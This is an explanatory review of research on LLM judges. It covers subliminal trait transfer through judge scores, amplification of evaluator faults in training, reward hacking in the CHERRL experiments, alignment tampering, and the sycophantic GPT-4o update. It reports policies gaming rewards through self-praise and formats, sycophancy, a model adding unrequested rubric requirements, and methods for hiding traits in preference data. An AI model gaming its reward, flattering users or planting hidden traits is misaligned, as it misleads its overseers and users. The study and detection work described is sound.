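Some wording changes shift verdicts in a consistent direction. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that in all four conditions, small changes such as calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" produced higher rates of "harmful" verdicts than prompts with equivalent meaning. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording a request reduced judges' agreement with their own earlier verdicts on all four tasks, across 25 judges.

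Careful edits can also make little difference. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, this increased agreement among the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement, but did not detectably change their agreement with human experts. The increased agreement among judges was therefore not a sign of greater accuracy, though the edit did no clear harm either. Han and Kim tested each rubric on the kind of data for which they had revised it, so their result doesn't rule out drift on other kinds of data.

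The largest accidental change occurred when Asgari and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review a hand-written rubric for the security reports without showing it any labels. The model added requirements that the task had never included, such as advice on how to fix each problem, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. A report had to satisfy every item, so one unnecessary requirement could fail it. Small faults also add up. If ten items each independently fail 5% of correct reports, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, will pass.

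Validation can miss this kind of fault without any change of domain. Another rubric, which Opus had drafted itself, passed only 5.6% of correct reports but caught 98.6% of flawed ones. If 90% of the test reports are flawed, its accuracy is

$$0.1 \times 0.056 + 0.9 \times 0.986 \approx 0.89.$$

On a balanced set, the accuracy is 52%. Reporting the pass rate for correct reports separately would expose the problem. Asgari and colleagues also tested a set of checks that accepts or rejects rubric edits based partly on labelled reports. On new cases of the same task, the checks kept nine of ten drifting rubrics within five points of their starting quality. A developer facing the drift that Ding and colleagues describe has no labels from the target and would have to collect some before using these checks.

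## Judge traits that pass through scores with no visible content

A judge can pass on a preference that appears neither in its rubric nor in the answers it scores, so reading the rubric won't reveal it. In one experiment, a judge prompted to love lions chose between lists of numbers, and a model trained on its choices became more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

In what researchers call subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that never mention it. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. In their experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, a "teacher" model prompted to be obsessed with cats continued sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes became obsessed with cats too, giving answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal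 Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, note that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, suggest why. Giving the teacher a preference moves its weights in some direction. If training on the teacher's numbers moves the student's weights partly in the same direction, the student acquires the preference too.

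A judge's scores carry much less information than a teacher's text. The student trains on its own answers, and the judge only ranks or scores them. A label that says which of two answers is better carries at most one bit, while a page of numbers written by a teacher can carry hundreds.

### Preference labels on lists of numbers

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether labels alone are enough. A neutral student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. A second copy of the same model served as the judge, with a prompt saying that it loved cats, lions or pandas. The judge's score for a list $c$ was

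$$\Delta s(c) = \log p(c \mid \text{animal prompt}) - \log p(c \mid \text{neutral prompt}),$$

which is high when the animal prompt makes the list more likely. The list with the highest score became the preferred answer and the one with the lowest score the rejected answer. The researchers then trained one student with DPO on these labels and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. A control student learned from pairs that a neutral judge had chosen.

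The students answered multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal. The table gives the change in the target animal's probability, apparently in percentage points.

| Animal | Normal labels, compared with control | Swapped labels, compared with control | Gap between normal and swapped | Gap after a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
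| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

Swapping the labels reversed the effect for cats and lions, which is good evidence that the effect came from the labels. There was hardly any effect for pandas.

Magistrali and colleagues compare these gaps with the shifts from training on a biased teacher's own numbers, which were 6.52 for cats, 1.40 for lions and 4.64 for pandas. But the gap between normal and swapped labels includes a shift in each direction, so half the gap is a fairer comparison. By that measure, labels produced about as large a shift as the teacher's numbers for cats, a larger one for lions and a smaller one for pandas.

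Each example could also carry more than the single bit that the paper describes. The judge picked the best and the worst of five lists, which allows 20 outcomes, or up to 4.3 bits.

In the second round, each trained student wrote new lists for the judge to label. According to the paper's abstract, the trait strengthens over repeated rounds, but this happened only with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the student on the preferred lists and ignores the rejected ones. With that method, the gaps grew from 1.2–2.3 to 1.9–3.7. With DPO, which had much larger effects on cats and lions in the first round, all three gaps shrank.

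### When the judge gives a verdict in text

Most LLM judges write a verdict, and developers don't usually compare a judge's probabilities under two prompts. Magistrali and colleagues therefore also showed the judge two lists and asked it to reply with the letter of the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". They averaged the probability of each choice over both orders of presentation, then counted how often the student trained on normal labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the student trained on swapped labels did. This happened on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas.

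Magistrali and colleagues describe this as weaker transmission and a sign that text verdicts are robust. I don't think the numbers support that. If the labels had no effect, the two students should each win about half the time, but the student with swapped labels won on every question about cats. Either the trait passed in reverse or the two students differed for unrelated reasons. The experiment had one student for each set of labels, and its error bars cover only the variation between questions, so it can't show which explanation is right.

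Another judge that had already acquired its preference through training gave equally mixed results. With the animal prompt added, normal labels won on 84% of questions for lions, 62% for pandas and 2% for cats. Text verdicts may well be a weaker channel, but this experiment does not establish that they are safe.

### Full scores from one judge

Subtracting the neutral judge's score isolates the animal preference, but a developer training a model would have no reason to do that. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) estimate that this subtraction would remove 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect in their set-up. They tested whether a trait still gets through when the student receives the whole score.

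The experiments used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method in which the student makes several attempts at one prompt and learns from how each attempt scores relative to the others. The students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote lists of numbers or invented words. Each student's judge was a copy of the student's starting model, but with a preference for one animal. A list's score was the log-probability the judge gave it.

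Each student had a twin with the same starting weights, whose judge favoured a different animal. If one judge favours warblers and the other slugs, let $B$ be the student's average log-probability for "warbler" minus that for "slug" on 40 preference questions. The transfer is

$$S = \tfrac12\big(\Delta B_{\text{warbler judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{slug judge}}\big).$$

Any change that both students share cancels out. This matters because the shared changes varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the transfer.

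Kim and Choi's experiment had 48 cells, which combined two students, two kinds of list, six pairs of animals and two ways of giving the judge its preference (a prompt or fine-tuning). They excluded two cells because the starting model produced too few valid lists, and repeated each of the others with 8 to 28 pairs of students. They detected transfer in 17 cells at a 5% false-discovery rate, so only about one of the 17 should be a false alarm. They detected it in one more cell at a slightly looser threshold. All 18 shifts were toward the judge's preference, and six came from lists that contained only numbers.

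The trait was partly visible in one of the 17 cells. Early in training, 13% to 18% of the outputs in that cell contained words such as "squishy" or "goo", and the judge that favoured slugs rewarded them. The other 16 cells still pass without it.

The shifts were small, with an average $S$ of about 0.035 across the 18 cells. Since $S$ is half the difference between the twins, the ratio of their likelihoods for the two animals differs by a factor of

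$$e^{2\times 0.035} \approx 1.07.$$

If one student were equally likely to say "warbler" and "slug", its twin would say "warbler" about 51.7% of the time. Kim and Choi also sampled actual answers in 12 cells. In two of them, the choice of animal moved toward the judge's by less than one percentage point, and neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. In one cell that they trained for twice as long, $S$ peaked at 0.100 and then fell to 0.018, so the effect did not keep growing with training.

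Kim and Choi present this as a risk in standard GRPO with an LLM judge. GRPO is standard, but most LLM judges grade answers by a rubric, not by the probability they assign to the text. Replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference, so the trait can pass through without precise scores. But a judge that grades from 0 to 4 would give many of these lists the same grade, which might remove much of the signal.

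### Four stages from score to behaviour

Kim and Choi explain why some traits get through and others don't by dividing the process into four stages:

- Emission: the judge's trait changes the scores it gives.
- Absorption: the changed scores favour lists that pull the student toward the trait.
- Transfer: these pulls add up over the course of training.
- Behaviour: the shift reaches the answers the student gives.

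Emission appeared in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges scoring invented words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. Judges scoring numbers differed in how much they favoured large ones, but these differences were unrelated to the size of the real animals.

Much of this came from merely naming the animal in the prompt. Changing "You love" to "You hate" left most of the pattern in place. In the six cells used for this test, the trait passed in five with "love", three with "hate" and two with a neutral mention. When both judges' prompts named both animals and differed only in the preference they expressed, emission fell to a fifth or less. A prompt may therefore pass on an association with whatever it names, even if it expresses no preference for it.

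Absorption depends on the student as well as the judge. For each list $c$, let $d(c)$ be half the difference between the two judges' standardized scores. Let $k(c)$ be the amount by which making that list more likely also raises the student's preference margin $B$. The first training step then changes $S$ by about

$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} d(c_i)\,k(c_i) = \eta N\,\mathrm{corr}(d,k)\,\sigma_d\,\sigma_k,$$

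where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ is the number of lists, and $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_k$ are the spreads of $d$ and $k$. The right-hand side is the covariance of $d$ and $k$, multiplied by $\eta N$.

Suppose the judges' differences on four lists are 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. If the values of $k$ are 2, 1, −1 and −2, multiplying each difference by its $k$ and adding the results gives 0.6, and the student moves toward the first judge's animal. A negative sum would move the student toward the other animal. If the values of $k$ are instead 2, −2, 1 and −1, the sum is zero. The judges disagree just as much as before, but their disagreement is unrelated to the student's preference.

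The formula also shows how a weak trait can pass to a student even when it makes up only a small part of the score. Almost all of what the two judges share drops out of $d$, so both students learn the same things from it and it doesn't hide the difference.

Kim and Choi tested this account in two cells by giving both students the average of the two judges' scores, and the transfer disappeared. I would treat this mainly as a check on the experiment, because twins that receive the same reward should not differ on average, whatever the mechanism. Doubling the difference between the judges was a more informative test, but transfer rose in one cell and fell in the other, and neither change was significant.

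### Judges from other models

Switching to a judge from another model family largely removed the effect. Emission remained in 45 of 46 cells, but the judges now favored different lists, and transfer was not significant in any cell. The precision-weighted average $S$ was 0.002, compared with 0.016 for judges built on the student's own model. Judges with 8 billion parameters also produced no significant transfer in any of 16 tests, even when they came from the student's own family.

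This suggests that not using a copy of the student as its judge is an easy precaution, but it may not protect against labels on ordinary text. Hu and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter model to select 25,000 comparisons from a public set of 740,000. The method they used, logit-linear selection, keeps the comparisons whose labels best match a hidden prompt, measured by much the same difference of log-probabilities that Magistrali and colleagues used. One prompt was for sycophancy and another was for an evil AI. Training on the selected comparisons increased the targeted trait in five models, four of them unrelated to the selecting model. The method changed no labels, so a search for false labels would have found nothing.

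### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi also gave some judges prompts about loving to be rude, harsh or persuasive, and paired them with judges prompted to be polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Each of the 12 cells had 40 pairs of students.

By the end of training, six cells showed significant transfer, four toward the judge's disposition and two away from it. The two reversals fit the four-stage account, because $k$ changes as the student learns, so a score that first moves the student one way can later move it the other way. The largest standardized effect, 0.95, came from a judge that favoured harshness. This is the average shift divided by its spread across pairs of students, so it shows that the shift was consistent, not that it was large.

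The questions prompted students to describe their own manner, for example by completing "I am" with one of the two adjectives. In three cells, the student's implied choice moved toward the judge's disposition by at most one percentage point. Kim and Choi call this a safety risk, and it is a reason for caution, but they did not test whether the students treated users more harshly.

### Why reading the labels doesn't help

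A reviewer who reads the labels sees one list of numbers preferred to another, with no correct answer to check them against. Something similar can happen with ordinary text. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied the public training pipeline of OLMo 3, an open model. DPO made the model more likely to give up a correct answer when a user pushed back, raising the rate from 12% to 32%.

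About half of the comparisons paired a preferred answer from a large Qwen model with a rejected one from a small Qwen model that was far less sycophantic. Training on these alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing their labels gave 0.6%. Yet Blank and colleagues found no open sycophancy of this kind in the data, and removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. The teachers wrote the answers, which can carry more information than a judge's scores, but the trait was just as hard to find in any single example.

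Filtering out suspicious features can also move the signal elsewhere. In *A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026), banning the character that most clearly gave away a teacher's trait made a new telltale character appear in 102 of 192 cases. The broadest ban tested still cut the trait passed to a student to about a quarter of its unfiltered level, so filtering can help but is not a complete defence.

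### Finding the trait in the whole dataset

A trait that is invisible in each example can be recoverable from all of them together. Hu and colleagues look for the system prompt $s$ that makes the dataset most likely. If a model with prompt $s^*$ wrote the data, the expected loss under another prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

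The second term measures the difference between the outputs under the two prompts. It is never negative and is zero for the true prompt, so a perfect search would find $s^*$ or a prompt with the same effect. The method, SALVE, first fits a prompt made of numbers rather than words, then uses the model to translate it into words and keeps the wording that best fits the data.

On number lists from teacher models that preferred one animal, SALVE identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs. It could do so even when a student trained on the same data had not picked up the preference. It also worked on the comparisons selected for sycophancy or misalignment, where one recovered prompt began "Imagine you're a malevolent AI." For nearly every student model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which another language model could usually guess the trait. Randomly chosen comparisons almost never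 led to such a guess.

The researchers had planted one strong hidden trait in each of these datasets. SALVE can also invent details, and a single prompt may capture only the most obvious effect in a mixed dataset. The results are still good evidence that a statistical search can find a trait in labels that a reader would miss.

### Checking a judge before training

Kim and Choi propose measuring emission and absorption before training begins. The developer has the judge score the student's outputs under a disposition and then under its opposite, and checks whether the difference in scores aligns with the student's own preference. In the 12 cells on manner, the three with the weakest alignment showed no transfer, and the other nine began to move in the predicted direction. But alignment was positive in all nine, so these cells did not test whether the method can predict a shift away from the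 judge's disposition.

In the animal experiments, absorption was better at ranking risks than at giving a yes-or-no warning. Its correlation with transfer was 0.63 across 40 pairs of animals with prompted judges. But when Kim and Choi used it to predict which cells would show significant transfer, it was right 57% of the time, less than the 61% they would have got by always predicting "no". The cell with the strongest absorption, 0.42, had almost no transfer.

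The check also requires the developer to name the disposition in advance. Because the developer puts that disposition into the prompt, the result shows how easily it could pass from this judge to this student, not whether the judge already has it. A developer with a trusted earlier version of the judge could have both versions score the same outputs and see whether the differences between their scores resemble those the disposition produces. Kim and Choi did not test this comparison, and it would still miss a trait nobody thought to look for.

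## How training against a poisoned evaluator enlarges the fault

The judges with animal preferences moved their students only slightly. Many other faults grow, because selection and training both favor the highest-scoring answers, and scoring errors partly determine which answers those are.

The simplest case is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and the evaluator picks the one with the highest score. Suppose 10% of the answers carry a flaw, and the evaluator overrates it so much that a flawed answer beats any sound one. A sound answer then wins only if all N are sound. With 16 answers, the flaw appears in

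$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81\%$$

of selections. The model still writes flawed answers 10% of the time, but users see them 81% of the time.

Most scoring errors are less extreme. If the scores of sound answers follow a normal distribution and the flaw adds half a standard deviation to an answer's score, selecting the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises the flaw's rate from 10% to about 20%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for the increase. Let $g(y)$ be 1 for a flawed answer and 0 for a sound one, and let $U(y)$ be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than $y$. If $p_N$ is the flaw's rate after best-of-N selection, then

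$$p_N - p_1 = N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g(y),\,U(y)^{N-1}\big).$$

When N is large, $U^{N-1}$ is close to zero for all but the top answers, so the average score of flawed answers matters much less than how often they appear at the top. Suppose again that 10% of answers are flawed, but half of these get the highest scores and half get the lowest. Flawed and sound answers could then have the same average score, and a developer who compared averages would find no bias. Best-of-16 selection would still raise the share of flawed answers from 10% to $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or about 56%.

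### From selection to training

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and the ideal policy under that penalty is

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. If a flaw adds $b$ points to otherwise equal answers, training multiplies the odds of that flaw by $e^{\beta b}$. A flaw that starts at 10% reaches 45% when $\beta b = 2$ and 86% when $\beta b = 4$. An error of a tenth of a point does as much damage as an error of a full point if $\beta$ is ten times as large.

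The starting rate matters too. When $\beta$ is small, the flaw's rate changes by about

$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{flawed}} - \bar r_{\text{sound}}),$$

where $p$ is the starting rate and $\bar r$ is an average score. For the same score gap, a flaw in 10% of answers at first grows about 90 times as fast as one in 0.1% of them. A policy that never produces the flaw gives training nothing to reinforce.

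These results describe an ideal optimum, which real training only approaches. Shapira and colleagues also ran computational experiments on sycophancy. They found that score gaps in favour of agreement were common and that the policy drifted in every configuration they considered.

### CHERRL: training with a known fault

In ordinary training, nobody knows how much of a rising score comes from better answers and how much from exploiting the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by planting a fault of known size. Their environment, CHERRL, which dates from June 2026, uses the reward

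$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer. The clean score runs from 0 to 1, so the bonus is worth half the scale, probably far more than most accidental biases.

The researchers trained the policy, a small model called Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on two datasets. HealthBench contains medical questions, and VerInstruct contains instructions with constraints that the answer must meet. On each dataset, they tried a bonus for certain words, for friendly closing phrases, for self-praise and for a particular format, usually an answer in three parts.

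The policy learned to exploit six of the eight bonuses, all except friendly closings on VerInstruct and the special format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare there for the policy to find them in the time available, which fits the $p(1-p)$ term above.

They date the onset of exploitation to the first training step at which two measures pass their thresholds. One is the gap between the biased and clean scores, with thresholds from 0.08 to 0.12. Since each bonus is worth 0.5, a gap that size means 16% to 24% of answers earn it. The other is the share of high-scoring answers that have the feature, with thresholds from 15% to 30%. They try 12 combinations of thresholds and take the most common result.

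| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |

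Onset here means the point when self-praise becomes a stable habit, which is later than its first appearance. The researchers read samples of high-scoring answers from 10 to 30 steps before the onset window and found some self-praise in 90% of them on HealthBench and all of them on VerInstruct.

### Does the odds ratio predict onset?

The odds ratio in the table measures whether good answers already tended to have the feature during the first 60 steps. If $B$ means that an answer has the feature and $T$ that its clean score is above 0.5, the ratio is

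$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{P(B \mid T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B \mid T)\big)}{P(B \mid \lnot T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B \mid \lnot T)\big)}.$$

For example, if 20% of good answers and 32% of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds of self-praise are 0.25 for good answers and 0.47 for poor ones, a ratio of 0.53. A low ratio should delay exploitation because answers that earn the bonus for self-praise tend to lose points for quality.

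In the six runs, a lower ratio tended to go with a later onset (rank correlation −0.83). But with so few runs, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the relation held, but their results weaken the case. With both bonuses, the word feature on HealthBench had a lower ratio than the format feature on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88, and 0.87 against 0.95) but an earlier onset (step 133 against 316, and 70 against 262). When they calculated the ratio from the first 30 steps instead of 60, the order was wrong for all three bonus sizes. The odds ratio may be useful for comparing features within one dataset, but it is not yet a dependable forecast.

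A larger bonus made the word feature spread faster on HealthBench, but not the format feature on VerInstruct. The word feature reached 20% of answers at step 139 with the smallest bonus and at step 80 with the largest, while the format feature reached 20% at about step 170 whatever the bonus. The researchers think the format spread slowly because it was hard for the policy to produce. When asked for it directly, the policy produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. But since tripling the bonus made no difference, the format might also have been spreading for some reason other than the bonus, and tracking it in a run without a bonus would show whether it was.

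### What the exploitation cost

The test scores in the table come from IFBench, which tests instruction following, for the VerInstruct models and from HealthBench for the others. Training with the clean judge raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. All three biased runs on VerInstruct left the model worse than before training. On HealthBench, the word and closing-phrase bonuses erased most of the gain, and self-praise left the model 6.7 points below its starting score.

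Self-praise was the slowest fault to appear and the most damaging on both datasets. A developer who checked for exploitation only during the first few hundred steps would have missed it.

A general test such as Arena-Hard could also have missed the damage. The VerInstruct model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on it, compared with 8.5 for the model trained with the clean judge. The researchers suspect that habits a model learns from one judge can mislead another.

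### Finding the onset in the training log

A developer normally has no separate clean score, so Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for exploitation in the training log. For each training step, the agent can read the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the bonus. It compares early and late answers, hypothesizes what has changed, measures how common the change is at different steps, and narrows the search to the period when the change spread.

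The researchers compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on four models, and with two simpler monitors that judged 16 fixed steps one at a time.

| Detector | Total error (steps) | Earliest alert, compared with onset | Latest alert, compared with onset | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 6 before | 82 after | 0 |
| Specialized agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 15 before | 84 after | 0 |
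| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | none before | 104 after | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 269 | 15 before | 136 after | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 274 | 180 before | 35 after | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 420 | 302 before | 34 after | 0 |
| Fixed monitor without scores | 217 (three runs) | 146 before | 53 after | 3 |
| Fixed monitor with scores | 300 (three runs) | 188 before | 74 after | 3 |

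The best version of the agent placed the onset 4, 7, 16 and 82 steps late in four runs and 5 and 6 steps early in the other two. The 82-step error was for the format feature, which spread so gradually that its onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 across the 12 threshold combinations. The agent's estimate of step 383 falls inside that range.

The specialized search procedure may help less than it appears to from the totals. Claude Code with the same Qwen model had a total error of 198 steps, but 104 of these came from one run, the word feature on VerInstruct. On the other five runs, its total error was 94 steps, slightly less than the specialized agent's 104.

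The test cannot measure a false-alarm rate because exploitation occurred in all six logs. A detector that always raised an alert would also have missed none of them. The researchers could have checked for false alarms using the two runs without exploitation, but they did not include them. The closest evidence comes from the early alerts. For example, Claude Code with Haiku raised an alert 302 steps before onset because it mistook growing answer length for the fault.

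The delays also don't show how soon a developer would be warned. Each detector read the log after training had finished, so it could use later steps to confirm that a change had lasted. An agent watching live at step 482 would have only a few steps of stable self-praise as evidence.

The agent was also better at identifying when the fault began than at identifying what it was. On HealthBench, it described the friendly closings as "meta-commentary padding" and the word feature as growing length, although it cited the telltale phrase "feel free" as evidence for the latter. A developer who acted on these descriptions might correct the wrong part of the reward.

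A run of the best version cost about five cents, so cost is no reason to skip the check. Limiting the number of searches made the agent less accurate, because it noticed the habit only once it was obvious. In one early trial with a different model, the agent compared little more than the first and last steps and put the habit's onset at step 631 instead of step 116. Someone reading a log by hand could make the same mistake, so Wang and colleagues recommend measuring a suspected habit at several points and then reading closely where it rises. These checks would not expose a trait with no visible content, such as the animal preferences that passed through lists of numbers.

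### How honest raters can produce a poisoned dataset

CHERRL's judge directly rewards the unwanted feature, but a feature can also spread when nobody likes it, if it tends to appear in better answers. This can happen because raters usually compare answers written by the model being trained, and their labels record which answer is better but not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) use that term for cases in which the model influences the preference data in this way.

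To show this, the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model so that, when a prompt contained a common phrase, its good answers kept mentioning "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each prompt for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a training pair.

Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41.21% of pairs, while only the rejected one did in 0.12%. GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself, since it chose the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time when two answers differed in little else. Twenty human raters who labelled 1,000 prompts produced the same pattern, with only the preferred answer mentioning AI in 36.05% of pairs and only the rejected one in 1.31%.

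Each of these labels could be correct, yet the whole dataset favours "AI" by a wide margin. A reward model trained on it scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of new pairs with otherwise similar content. The average advantage was 0.61 points, which suggests that the reward model learned most of the raters' preference as a preference for quality and only some of it as a preference for the word. That was enough for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, to raise the share of answers mentioning AI from 19.4% to nearly 100%. DPO had the same effect, and best-of-16 selection raised the share from 20% to 60%.

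Hahm and colleagues then varied how closely the word "AI" was tied to answer quality. When answers containing the word were only slightly better, best-of-16 selection raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When answers with and without the word were about equally good, the share did not rise. A slight advantage is enough because each comparison records only which answer was preferred, not by how much. In the data where the advantage was slight, 22.56% of pairs had "AI" only in the preferred answer and 0.66% had it only in the rejected answer, a ratio of 34 to 1.

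Even without the hidden phrase, best-of-16 selection took a model that wrote both kinds of answer to any prompt from 45.4% to 97.2%. Selection also amplified brand promotion, sexist claims and talk of self-preservation, as well as a harmless word.

### When the evaluator is not at fault

Replacing the reward model didn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models, all of which preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar. Best-of-N selection with these models still made the word more common, because the language model's good answers contained it. A matched-pair test would correctly show that none of the four favors the word, but selecting answers with them would still spread the flaw.

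The reverse experiment tested the effect of the poisoned evaluator alone. The researchers trained reward models on the tampered dataset, then used them to train two ordinary models whose better answers did not tend to mention AI. The share of answers with "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The poisoned evaluator therefore increased use of the word by itself, but much less than when the policy's better answers also tended to contain it. Tampered pairs mixed into Anthropic's ordinary comparisons had an effect once they made up 5% of the data.

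Attempts to stop the word from spreading also limited gains in quality. Two reward-modelling methods designed to ignore irrelevant features kept the word's share to at most 59% and 67%, but the trained models beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. A third method let the share reach 100%, but its model won more than 90% of comparisons. Repeatedly collecting new labels suppressed the word by the fifth round, but quality improved more slowly.

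The researchers' detection method flags prompts on which the model's answers fall into two distinct groups with different scores. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and two for an ordinary one, and the hidden trigger was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts. However, the method had a false-positive rate of 56% when used to identify which prompts contained the trigger.

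The researchers built the link between flaw and quality into their model, so the experiment does not show how often such links arise in normal training, which they call an open question. Before training, a developer who suspects a particular feature can check with little compute by measuring its share among best-of-1, best-of-4 and best-of-16 selections. A share that rises with the number of candidates is a warning, whether the cause lies in the evaluator or the policy.

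### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known deployed case, but OpenAI's account is more tentative than many retellings. The company says that thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are often a useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It describes the clicks as "likely amplifying the shift we saw" and does not say that they alone caused the model's sycophancy. The update's other changes involved memory and fresher data, among other things, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy". OpenAI published neither the weights of its reward signals nor a measure of the clicks' effect.

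OpenAI's earlier and shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". That fault is different from careless or dishonest clicking, because a user can sincerely like a flattering answer today and be worse off for it later.

Changing the weights of the reward signals could make training promote flattery that it previously suppressed. In a made-up example, the main reward signal takes one point off a flattering answer, while users' clicks add two. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, flattery lowers the total reward by $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$ points, and training suppresses it. At 60%, flattery raises the total reward by $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$ points, and training promotes it. Neither signal has changed, and each may have looked acceptable when tested separately.

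Expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable user trials and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since said that it will add sycophancy tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. Shapira and colleagues propose acting earlier, by subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses the user's stated belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level, but to apply it, a developer needs a reliable way to recognize such answers.

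OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o within days, but the effects of a reward signal that favoured goblins were harder to undo. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had the "Nerdy" personality.

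## Identifying bad judges from their agreement with one another

Training enlarges a judge's faults, so a developer wants to find them before training starts. The easiest evidence to get is usually the scores that several judges have already given to the same answers. If nine judges call an answer unsafe and the tenth calls it safe, the tenth is probably wrong, and a judge that disagrees with the others on hundreds of answers may well have a bad rubric. Statisticians turned this reasoning into a method decades before LLM judges existed. Unlike a learned aggregator, the method needs no ratings to train on, but it works only if the judges make mistakes independently.

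### Hidden labels and error tables

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered several observers who classify the same cases when nobody knows the right classification. Their model has two kinds of unknowns, the true label of each case and an error table for each observer. The table gives the probability of each verdict for each true label. For a safety judge, it might look like this:

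| True label | Judge says "safe" | Judge says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unsafe | 0.4 | 0.6 |

An error table gives more information than a single accuracy figure. An "unsafe" label from this judge multiplies the odds that the answer is unsafe by 0.6/0.1 = 6, while a "safe" label multiplies the odds that the answer is safe by only 0.9/0.4 = 2.25.

Anyone who knew the true labels could fill in the tables by counting, and anyone who knew the tables could work out the probable labels. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so they alternated between the two:

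1. Start with a guess at each label, such as the share of judges who voted for it.
2. Fill in each judge's table by counting. An answer that is two-thirds likely to be unsafe counts as two-thirds of an unsafe answer.
3. Use the tables to update the label probabilities, then return to step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

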